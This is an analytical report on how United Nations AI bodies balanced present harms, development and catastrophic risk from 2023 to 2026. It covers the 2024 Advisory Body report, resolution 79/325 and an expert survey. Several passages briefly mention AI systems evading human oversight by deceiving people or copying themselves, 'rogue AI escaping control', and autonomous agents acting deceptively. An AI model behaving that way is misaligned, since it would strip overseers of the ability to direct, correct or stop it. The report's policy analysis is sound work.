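# How the United Nations has weighed present harms, development and catastrophic risk from AI, 2023 to 2026

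## The UN bodies and the three ways of framing AI risk

Since October 2023 the United Nations (UN) has created three bodies to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The first was the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), 39 experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres brought together for a year to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its advice led to two standing bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 experts who assess the research on AI every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

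Each UN body had to decide which of three problems to put first. Biased and intrusive AI systems already harm people. Money, computing power and expertise are concentrated in a few countries, so most of the world may get little of AI's benefit and little say in its rules. The most capable systems could also cause harm on a very large scale if people misuse them or lose control of them. UN documents on AI tend to mention all three problems, and the dispute is mostly over their order of priority.

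### What the UN can and cannot do

The General Assembly consists of all 193 UN member states, each with one vote. Decisions on peace and security, certain elections and the budget need a two-thirds majority, and the rest need a simple majority, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Most of its resolutions are recommendations. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for people who run student simulations of the Assembly, describes them as "not legally binding on the Member States". The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)* lists the few exceptions, which concern the UN's own affairs: its regular budget, elections to two of its councils, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. An Assembly resolution can therefore ask governments to test AI models before release, or to share computing power with poorer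 countries, but it cannot require them to.

A resolution has more force inside the UN. The General Assembly can create a body, appoint its members and ask UN staff to support it, and no single government can veto these decisions. In February 2026 it appointed the Panel's 40 experts even though the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointment (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

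Resolutions can also influence law over time. *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (Institute of International Law, 1987) explains that a resolution can help form customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory, and can mark out what a later treaty should cover. A resolution's effect depends on who supports it. Consensus adds authority, and opposition weakens the effect if it is large or "qualitatively significant", which a vote against by a leading AI power might well be. Resolution 79/325, which set up the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, can contribute little to this process because it creates institutions and sets no rules of conduct for states.

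The United Nations estimates that the Assembly adopts about 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote. A state can join a consensus and still dislike parts of the text. Governments are less likely to carry out a resolution they never agreed to, so negotiators spend hours on single words. An easy way to keep every state's agreement is to list each group's concern without ranking them. An Assembly text on AI is therefore weak evidence of priorities unless it attaches money, staff or a deadline to something.

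The Secretary-General cannot bind governments either. Under the United Nations Charter he is the organisation's chief administrative officer, takes no instructions from any government, and may bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks threatens international peace. Beyond that, he can speak publicly and bring people together. Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023, with members drawn from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. At the launch of the Panel's first assessment in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. His successor takes office in January 2027, the US think tank CFR notes.

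An expert panel has even less formal power. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't commit their employers or governments to anything. The Advisory Body could propose new institutions, and it made seven recommendations. The Panel has a narrower job. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, member states asked it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and confined its work to non-military AI. For instance, the Panel may report how often the safeguards on a type of model fail in tests, but it must let governments decide whether to ban the model. The resolution does not give it the power to inspect companies, demand their data or stop a release.

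### Three places to start

The framing of AI risk determines which question policymakers ask first, and so what evidence they look for and what remedy they think of.

On the present-harms framing, AI policy should start from harms and rights violations that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. Suppose an employer sorts job applications with biased software, and a qualified woman from a marginalised group never gets an interview. The questions are who is answerable and how she gets redress, and the obvious remedies are audits, anti-discrimination law and the courts. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (the 2024 report), describes problems such as bias and invidious surveillance as "increasingly documented". The framing's great advantage is that nobody needs a forecast to establish the harm.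 However, if policymakers wait for documented victims, they will be late in responding to any harm that arrives suddenly.

The development framing starts from who benefits from AI and who can build, adapt and govern it. People who hold it talk about the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to shape it. The Advisory Body cited data from the consultancy McKinsey on funding for AI projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 targets that UN members set in 2015 for the year 2030. Between 2018 and 2023, only 10 per cent of the grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. The database covered mostly US foundations, so this figure reflects American philanthropy more than global giving. Companies in low- and middle-income countries received 25 per cent of private investment, but excluding China, the developing countries'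 share falls to 3 per cent. On this view, a clinic that never gets a useful diagnostic tool has suffered a loss, which is why the Advisory Body could list "underuse of AI" among the risks, although it doesn't obviously fit either of the other framings.

The catastrophic-risk framing starts from very large harms that the most capable systems might cause through misuse or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It had its own diplomatic track outside the UN. The United Kingdom gathered 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and the United Kingdom held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the statement reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers named models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors"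 in making chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The remedies are tests, agreed thresholds of danger, and duties on the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), all intended to apply before anyone is harmed.

People can accept more than one of these framings. An adviser may take engineered pandemics very seriously and still think the UN should first fund computing power for African universities, because other bodies already test models and few pay for the computers. A document can also combine framings. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" issues that need attention. They also welcomed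 policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their work plan covered only the last of these. They set out to identify the safety risks of frontier AI, build a shared scientific understanding of them and write national policies to match. The declaration looks balanced by topic, but what governments undertook to do puts it firmly under catastrophic risk.

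Some topics belong to more than one framing. Disinformation is a harm that people suffer now, and the Bletchley signatories also listed it among the risks that frontier systems may amplify. Remedies proposed under different framings can also conflict, as they do over open AI models, which users can run and adapt themselves. In the *Global Digital Compact*, the 2024 UN agreement on digital policy that committed member states to create the Panel and the Dialogue, governments encouraged partnerships to widen access to these models. For a country that cannot afford to build its own, an open model may be the only way to get a system in its own language. But someone worried about biological weapons may want the most capable models kept closed, since a developer cannot take back a model that anyone can copy. How much the two aims conflict depends on how capable the open models are, which changes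 every few months.

### Why the UN began with representation

The Advisory Body's first complaint was about who took part. In December 2023 it published an interim report which found that many communities had been largely missing from discussions of AI rules, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). Nine months later it had a number. For the 2024 report it took seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and checked which countries were party to each. The sample consisted of:

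- the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies, also from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, seven large advanced economies
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023
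- the ministerial text from Seoul in 2024

Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. Another 21 had joined just one. The absent countries were very unevenly spread across the UN's regional groups:

| Regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
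| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The seven countries that took part in everything in the sample were the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The figure is partly an artefact of the sample, which included a G7 statement that other countries were unlikely to have joined.

The figure of 118 is harder to dismiss, although the counting rules raise it. The Advisory Body left out regional efforts and the UN's own texts, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that its agency UNESCO adopted in 2021, and it did not count a country as taking part through its membership of the European Union or the African Union. Some of the seven initiatives are also open to countries that did not start them, but the Advisory Body responded that this might not bring in enough countries quickly enough. More generous rules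 would probably shrink the African and Asian gaps, but they would have to be very generous to close them, since 92 of 108 countries are absent.

The Advisory Body argued from both fairness, because AI affects people whose governments had no part in making the rules, and effectiveness. If some states stay outside a safety rule, developers can move there, and the states inside have a reason to loosen their own standards. The experts added that any future red line, perhaps comparable to the ban on human cloning, would work only if all countries agreed to it and someone monitored compliance. They accepted that small groups make sense early on, while governments are still experimenting. The effectiveness argument should appeal to people who fear catastrophe as much as to anyone, since a dangerous model can come from a country that has not agreed to the rules.

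Membership also affects the agenda. The Advisory Body found that the major initiatives had neglected subjects including access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. The first two are development concerns and the third is a present harm. The G77, the bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly, has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly. Moving the discussion to the UN was therefore likely to shift the balance between the framings, giving the AI divide more attention than it received at Bletchley.

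Universal membership does not give the UN influence over AI developers. The Advisory Body conceded that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how others use AI than most countries acting alone. Adding 118 governments to the discussion makes its conclusions more legitimate, but a laboratory in California or Hangzhou may not act on them.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **26 October 2023:** Guterres appoints the Advisory Body.
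- **21 December 2023:** The Advisory Body publishes its interim report.
- **19 September 2024:** The Advisory Body releases the 2024 report, with the count of 118 absent countries in the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the press notice for the launch.
- **22 September 2024:** Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future.
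- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 without a vote.
- **12 February 2026:** The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.
- **1 July 2026:** The Panel publishes its first assessment, the Preliminary Report. Guterres presents it in New York with the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, at an event recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).
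- **6 and 7 July 2026:** The Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

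## What the 2024 report put first

The 2024 report is 100 pages long and covers almost every worry people had about AI at the time, from biased hiring software to human extinction. Its priorities show in how the Advisory Body sorted the risks, what it asked governments to build and what it left for later. By those measures, development came first. The Advisory Body described risk mostly in terms of present harms, but the most concrete help it proposed was for countries that lack computing power, data and trained people. It left controls on the most capable systems to a possible future agency, which it decided not to recommend.

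### Sorting risks by who is exposed

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI preferred to start from the people and shared resources that AI could harm, an approach it called vulnerability-based. A conventional risk register starts from hazards, such as cyberattacks or faulty diagnoses, and ranks them by likelihood and severity. The body thought that a complete list of AI risks would be "a fool's errand", since the technology and its uses change too quickly. Under its approach, policymakers ask who is at risk, where they are and who should be accountable. The body meant this as a way to choose policy agendas, so it would affect what governments work on as well as how they describe it.

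The report used children as its example. A policymaker who starts from "privacy" will probably write one data protection rule for everybody. The people the Advisory Body consulted started from children and arrived at more specific duties. They wanted governments to require an assessment of how an AI system affects children, and developers to involve children in design. They also wanted a ban on using children as subjects for AI experiments. They worried about slow effects on a child's self-image and life choices, which a rule written for adults could easily miss.

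The full classification has four headings. The right-hand column below picks out the entries that come closest to the catastrophic-risk framing.

| Who or what is exposed | Typical entries | Weapons and very large harms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Discrimination, surveillance, predictive policing, access to jobs and housing | Lethal autonomous weapons, AI-assisted targeting, interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems |
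| Politics and society | Disinformation, elections, unfair treatment of groups, cultural diversity | Autonomous weapons, terrorism, the spread and escalation of conflict |
| Economy | Concentrated power, technological dependency, underuse of AI | Instability in financial systems and critical infrastructure |
| Environment | Heavy use of energy, water and minerals | None |

The classification has no entry for loss of control over AI. The closest phrase, "loss of human autonomy", is listed with manipulation and nudging and seems to refer to people's control over their own lives rather than over a machine. Chemical, biological and nuclear dangers take up part of one line in a list that also includes loneliness and driverless cars. The classification has no column for likelihood or severity, so it gives a wrong medical diagnosis the same weight as a biological attack.

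The method partly explains this. It looks for differences in exposure, and asking who is at risk and where doesn't narrow anything down if a harm would reach everybody. But the Advisory Body could have added a heading for humanity as a whole, as it had for the environment. The expert survey it commissioned in May 2024 already included one such risk, loss of human control over AI agents.

A defender of the method could reply that disasters also harm some people more than others. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people in countries with few hospitals, and asking who should be accountable would lead to the developers of the model that helped to design it. The Advisory Body described its framework as open-ended, so later users could extend it in this way, though the experts did not do so in 2024.

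The Advisory Body used its firmest language about weapons. It wrote that kill decisions "should not be automated through AI", and it wanted "clear red lines" around unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. At the time, 120 member states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called on states to finish negotiating it by 2026, and the Advisory Body urged governments to follow up. It also wanted states to keep powerful and potentially autonomous systems away from criminal and terrorist groups.

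The red lines would restrict particular uses of AI, whether the system is a crude targeting program or a frontier model, and they are based largely on existing humanitarian law. They are not among the seven formal recommendations, and the Advisory Body wanted the UN office that would support those recommendations to focus on civilian AI.

### The seven recommendations

Three of the recommendations concern shared knowledge and rules, three concern the distribution of AI's benefits, and one concerns coordination inside the UN.

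| Recommendation | Purpose | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Shared knowledge and rules | Assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks every year |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Shared knowledge and rules | Bring governments and others together twice a year |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Shared knowledge and rules | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and find gaps |
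| 4. Capacity development network | Distribution | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Distribution | Pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Distribution | Set common principles and model agreements for training data |
| 7. AI office | Coordination | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

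The scientific panel would have 30 to 50 members, run initially for three to five years, and mostly collate existing research. Its proposed schedule leans towards development, because the members would publish a digest every quarter on how AI could serve the SDGs but report on emerging risks only when needed. The annual report would cover both. The dialogue was more balanced, since one of its two yearly meetings could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments could also use it to voluntarily tell one another about serious AI incidents.

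The Advisory Body proposed a standards exchange where engineers, companies and civil society groups could compare existing AI standards, rather than have the UN write more. It saw a need for this because the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from 3 by 2018, without agreeing on definitions of fairness, safety or transparency. A health ministry might therefore buy a system that counts as safe under one standard and find that another defines safety differently.

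The distribution proposals are more concrete. None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters was in a developing country. The Advisory Body admitted that this was a rough measure, because most of those machines are of limited use for advanced AI. About half of the leading health data sets came from a dozen organisations, all but two in North America. The capacity network would ideally put at least one or two centres in every region, where officials could train and local researchers could book time on shared machines. The data framework would produce model contracts and arrangements such as data trusts, in which trustees control access to a group's data on terms the group sets. It would not create new legal rights over data.

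The fund was the only proposal with a cost estimate. The experts estimated that the world needed between $350 million and $1 billion a year to build AI capacity, including donated equipment and services. Even the upper figure was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. The lower figure was about six times what the UN's Joint SDG Fund, an existing pool for development projects, received from donors that year. The new fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", for instance by providing enough shared computing to train a modest model that advises farmers in their own language. It would not have brought poor countries to the frontier of AI development.

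The AI office would be small and would borrow staff from other parts of the UN. The Advisory Body called it "glue".

None of the seven proposals would limit frontier development. A company could ignore all of them and still train a model of any size and release it without outside tests. The Advisory Body did suggest "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions", the main subject of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, as an early priority for the dialogue. In a footnote, it added that participants could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable AI systems. The fund could also pay for safety testing tools. But these measures depend on discussion or voluntary use.

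The recommendations also offered little enforcement for people whom AI had already harmed. The experts wrote that accountability and remedies were often missing and that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance. Some of the organisations they consulted asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth". But none of the institutions they recommended could hear a complaint from someone denied a loan by a biased system, or order a company to compensate her. The closest they came was a plan for common standards on where training data comes from, which might help her lawyer trace the fault. If governments had fully carried out all seven recommendations, the most immediate gains would have gone to people short of computing power, data and training.

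The Advisory Body described one future in which fewer and fewer corporations build ever larger models, and another in which many small and medium-sized models work together. It wrote that its recommendations were meant to make the second more likely. This amounts to an indirect policy on frontier AI, since it would work by building up alternatives. But a fund worth less than 1 per cent of private investment was unlikely to change the industry's direction by itself.

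### Catastrophe in the interim and final reports

The experts had been blunter about catastrophe nine months earlier, in their first report, the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023). They published its thirty pages only two months after the group formed, as Kaye (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*. They listed among the risks a concern about uncontrollable AI, "including the possibility that it could pose an existential threat to humanity", and noted in the same sentence that people disagree about whether and how to assess such a threat. Further on, they warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control".

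They concluded from this that the world needed the capacity to monitor such dangers, report them and respond rapidly. They invoked the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental policy under which scientific uncertainty does not justify inaction. A table listed fifteen functions for international governance, with the time each might take to set up. Rating existing and upcoming models on a scale from no risk to untenable could begin within 6 to 12 months. Enforcement, verification and an emergency response with "off-switches" would take 36 months.

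The final report attributes the fear of human extinction to other people. The experts recalled meeting some people who expected boundless opportunities from AI and others who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". They took neither side and wrote that they had "focused on the near-term opportunities and risks, based on science".

That last phrase implies that near-term risks rest on science in a way that more distant ones do not. That view is defensible, since there is far better evidence of biased software than about machines nobody has built. But the Advisory Body also argued for global governance on the grounds that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. If experts cannot predict how AI will evolve, they have reason to doubt any confident forecast about extinction, including one that it is far off.

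Much of what the 2024 report left out disappeared when the experts changed their method. In December 2023 they examined risk through the technical limits of AI systems, misuse, people's relationship with machines, and vulnerability. They put the existential threat in a separate category called "larger safety issues". By September 2024 they organised risks only by vulnerability, with no category for larger safety issues. The 2024 report mentions the precautionary principle only in a footnote about environmental law. Neither the plan to rate models on a risk scale nor the off-switches became a recommendation.

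Comments on the interim report may explain part of the change. According to the Advisory Body, respondents said that governments would have to agree on treaty obligations before anyone built institutions to enforce them. Respondents of every type gave the most support to the principle that governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law.

The United States wanted the Advisory Body to do much less. In feedback that dig.watch reproduces below the interim report, the US government called any proposals for new processes, panels, funds or partnerships "premature". It preferred to leave AI in food to the UN's food agency and AI in weather to its meteorological agency, because it thought the risks of AI depend on where people use it. It also doubted that a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, could work for AI. It argued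 that climate scientists agreed on a good deal when the IPCC succeeded, but AI researchers were still divided over what counts as evidence, so a panel's findings would reflect "the particular intuitions of the selected experts".

The Advisory Body recommended a panel anyway, along with a dialogue and a fund. It partly addressed the objection about consensus by asking the panel to identify both the areas where scientists agree and those that need more research. The experts dropped the harder functions from their recommendations but kept the softer institutions that the United States opposed, so American pressure cannot fully explain their choices. Those choices look more like a judgement about what most governments would accept.

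### An agency for later

The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI, but it chose not to recommend one. Its consultations had convinced it that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted steps that the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

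It did describe what might change its mind. The possible thresholds were:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which the experts said was not present in the systems of 2024

An agency created in response could set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states meet their obligations. It could also monitor systems that threaten international peace or might cause grave breaches of human rights, and coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm. Stronger international action on both catastrophic risk and redress for victims depends on this agency, which the Advisory Body had put off creating.

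The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States accept its inspections and promise not to turn nuclear material into weapons in return for help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. A similar bargain for AI might address both development and catastrophic risk, since a government could accept safety checks in exchange for access to computing power. The experts hinted at this when they wrote that a future mechanism for enforcing red lines might include pooled research and shared benefits "as part of the bargain".

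They also saw why the comparison might fail. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, cost a great deal and are hard to hide, and the experts expected none of this to be true of AI weapons. Elsewhere they observed that the most advanced AI systems, "arguably the most important to control", were becoming more expensive even as the cost of any given system fell. Both observations can be true, because a new frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to copy and use. Inspectors would then be most likely to succeed during training, before copies spread. The Advisory Body did not develop this point.

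The Advisory Body declined to recommend an agency, but a few paragraphs later it warned that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that governments may act too late if they wait until they can see a threat.

The two positions are compatible if someone monitors the risks. On the most charitable reading, the scientific panel does this, the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss what it finds, and states build something stronger after a warning. The first threshold fits this reading because it refers to the prospect of uncontrollable systems, so it could be met before anyone has built one.

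If "prospect" means a possibility that nobody can exclude, the threshold had already been crossed in December 2023, when the experts wrote that they could not rule out rogue AI. If it means something more likely, they needed to say how likely and who would decide, but they did neither. They suggested that the panel could commission research on the question through its quarterly digests, but they had designed those digests to show how AI could serve the SDGs.

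Timing is an even harder problem. The interim report estimated that states would need 24 to 36 months to work out new norms and 36 months to set up enforcement or verification. If the treaty has to come before the agency, as respondents to the consultation said, the two steps would take five to six years. The precedents the Advisory Body cited are discouraging. Efforts to ban chemical weapons began at The Hague in 1899 and led to a full convention only in 1993. Meanwhile, the experts thought there was a "high probability" of technical breakthroughs that would dramatically change the current models.

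The position therefore makes sense only if we assume that the warning will come several years before the danger and that governments will act on it at once. The experts gave no reason to expect either. They may not all have shared these assumptions, since the report was a "majority consensus" and no member had to endorse every point.

### Critics and the best replies

Rights groups mostly supported the UN's effort but complained about gaps. Global Partners Digital, a rights organisation that had worked closely with the Advisory Body's members, welcomed the process in its paper *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) as a chance for the UN to lead coordination in a fragmented field. In *UN Global Digital Compact*, the digital rights group Access Now called for global norms based on human rights law and wanted governments to begin by acting on the Advisory Body's findings.

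ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, criticized the interim report more sharply, accusing the Advisory Body of understating "an entire category of risk", the danger to journalists and the media. It found this especially odd in a document that claimed to look at risk from the perspective of vulnerable communities. The criticism exposes a weakness in the method, because a classification built around vulnerable groups can only help the groups it includes.

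The final version partly addresses it. The Advisory Body widened the entry on freedom of expression to cover information as well, and included ideas from its consultations for supporting fact-checkers, fighting deepfakes and preventing governments from using such measures as a pretext for censorship. Journalists still don't have their own entry in the classification. The best defence is that the experts never presented the list as complete, but that may not reassure journalists working under hostile governments.

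In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which called for closing digital divides. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, civil society groups also objected that the resolution relied on "stronger partnerships" when further commitments, including funding, were needed. They added that the interim report did not supply the missing details. Six months later the Advisory Body gave a good answer on funding by proposing the global fund with a price range, though governments and companies would have to provide the money.

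People who fear catastrophe have a different objection, that waiting leaves too little time. According to a 2025 report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, many forms of AGI could emerge before the end of the decade. International governance systems will take years to establish, so the work has to start now (quoted in dw2blog, 2025). Competition adds to the problem because companies and countries racing one another put speed ahead of safety. The first danger on the report's list is that the consequences of AGI may be irreversible. This argument applies directly to the decision to wait, though the passage is not a review of the 2024 report.

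The best reply is that an agency founded in 2024 would have had nothing to enforce. Nuclear inspectors check whether states comply with agreements that 182 of them have signed, and no comparable agreement existed for frontier AI. Without one, an agency would have had to invent its own standards, and most governments lacked the expertise to judge them. On this view, a panel and a dialogue are the right first steps because modest institutions can grow if states accept them, and a more ambitious one would protect nobody if states rejected it.

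This is a strong argument against creating an agency straight away, but a much weaker one against preparing to create one. The Advisory Body could have urged governments to open talks on the treaty that an agency would need, as it did for autonomous weapons, and this would have taken little effort. It might also have recommended a looser body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force has no treaty behind it and relies on peer review and the damage to a country's reputation if it doesn't comply. The Advisory Body discussed it as a useful model for AI but left it out of its recommendations.

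## The survey and consultations behind the 2024 report

The 2024 report draws partly on the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a poll that the Advisory Body commissioned. The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, the UN's technology office at the time, ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. They worried most about disinformation, military AI and inequality, and ranked loss of control near the bottom. This ranking fits the Advisory Body's near-term focus, but the poll covered only the following 18 months. Surprisingly, experts from outside the West worried more about loss of control than Western experts did.

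### How the experts ranked 14 harms

The experts rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that existing or new harms from AI in each of 14 areas would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. Half of them were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group (WEOG), which covers western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The last two columns below give each half's average scores, from figures the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published.

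| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | WEOG average | Non-WEOG average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
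| State use that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harms to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
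| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Present harms and development concerns both rank near the top. Catastrophic risk is harder to place because it is split between two items. Loss of control falls under unintended autonomous actions, which ranks second from the bottom, but catastrophic misuse falls under malicious use by non-state groups, which worried 72 per cent of respondents. The poll's examples for that second item were crime and terrorism, so an expert who feared an engineered pandemic would have chosen the same item as one who feared phone scams using cloned voices.

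The experts also disagreed more about autonomous actions than the low average suggests. Sixteen per cent were very concerned and 14 per cent were not concerned at all. For information integrity, the figures were 51 per cent and 2 per cent.

The seven recommendations don't follow this ranking closely. Disinformation ranked first, but the report proposed no institution dedicated to it. Military AI ranked second but fell outside the civilian focus of the proposed AI office. Inequality ranked third, and the report proposed a fund, a training network and a data framework to address it. The poll therefore can't be the main reason the 2024 report gave development so much weight.

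Of the experts, 74 per cent expected technical change to speed up over the following 18 months and 89 per cent expected adoption to speed up, while nobody expected adoption to slow. Half had become more worried about AI over the previous three months, and almost nobody had become less worried. Of those who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps, to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

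The Advisory Body also asked experts whom AI might harm, in keeping with its vulnerability-based method. Of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

### Loss of control worries experts outside the West

In the Pulse Check, non-WEOG experts scored unintended autonomous actions at 3.28, while WEOG experts scored them at 2.95. Only one of the other 13 items, wrong information in critical fields, had a larger gap in that direction. These scores are evidence against part of the usual picture of regional differences, since people often assume that fear of losing control over AI is a Western preoccupation. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) gives that picture, in which Western worries typically centre on jobs, privacy and existential risk, while unequal benefits and "data colonialism" matter more elsewhere.

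Non-WEOG experts gave higher scores on 12 of the 14 items, so greater general worry or more generous use of the scale probably explains some of the difference on autonomous actions. But the gap on that item was about a third of a point, compared with an average of only 0.13 across all the items. The Asia-Pacific scores are even stronger evidence that these general tendencies don't fully explain the gap, because experts from that region had the lowest overall concern of any region, at 3.79 against 3.93 for WEOG, yet scored autonomous actions at 3.31. The African average for autonomous actions was 3.32 and the Latin American and Caribbean average 3.33. Eastern Europe was the exception, at 2.85, but only 13 people from that region took part.

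The three largest gaps concerned wrong information in critical fields, autonomous actions and corporate use that harms customers. One possible explanation, which the poll did not test, is dependence on foreign technology. A hospital that imports a diagnostic system may have no way to inspect or correct it, and its patients may have little influence over a company on another continent. If dependence is the explanation, some of the worry about control could have the same cause as worry about the AI divide.

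The result has several limits:

- **Priority:** Non-WEOG experts still ranked autonomous actions 13th out of 14. They were more worried about them than WEOG experts were, but they were much more worried about weapons and inequality.
- **Wording:** The examples for this item were loss of human control over autonomous agents and deceptive or manipulative behaviour by them. Someone could worry about either without expecting a catastrophe.
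- **Nationality:** The regional groups follow nationality, and 38 of the 173 non-WEOG experts lived in WEOG countries. The non-WEOG half also included 14 experts from China, a leading AI power, so it does not stand for poor countries alone.
- **Chance:** The published averages have no margins of error. Judging by the spread of the answers, a random sample of this size would have a margin of about 0.27 points either way. The gap is slightly larger than that, but anyone who compares 14 items has 14 chances to find a large gap by luck.

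The poll is therefore good evidence that experts outside the West also worry about loss of control, though it gives little support to the idea that they would rank it first.

### Differences by gender and expertise

Gender made a bigger difference than region on several items. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 items. The widest gaps were on human rights violations (4.12 against 3.49), discrimination (4.21 against 3.61) and the environment (3.83 against 3.29). The gap was smaller on autonomous actions (3.26 against 3.01). Men made up about 55 per cent of both the WEOG and the non-WEOG experts, so gender does not explain the regional result.

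Technical experience mattered much less. The 127 people who had trained or developed AI were slightly less concerned about most items, but their average concern about autonomous actions was within 0.1 points of everyone else's. This fits poorly with two popular claims, that people who build AI dismiss the danger because they understand the technology and that they fear it more for the same reason. A larger share of the men than of the women had this experience, but women were more worried than men both with and without it.

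### What 18 months leaves out

UN staff drew the invitations from their own contacts and the Advisory Body's, including people who had attended its expert sessions. They then added names that early respondents suggested, particularly from regions that such discussions tend to neglect. The respondents were therefore not a random sample of the world's AI experts, and a different network might have produced a different ranking. UN staff did not publish the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. The Advisory Body described the respondents as a "strong, balanced global sample", and they were more balanced than the guest list at Bletchley, since 67 were African and 155 were women. About three-quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI or technology, and just over a third had trained or developed AI.

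The 18-month horizon probably matters more. Disinformation and biased software were already harming people in May 2024, so it was easy to expect these harms to continue through late 2025. An expert who thought uncontrollable AI was a serious danger in the 2030s could honestly answer "not concerned" about the next 18 months.

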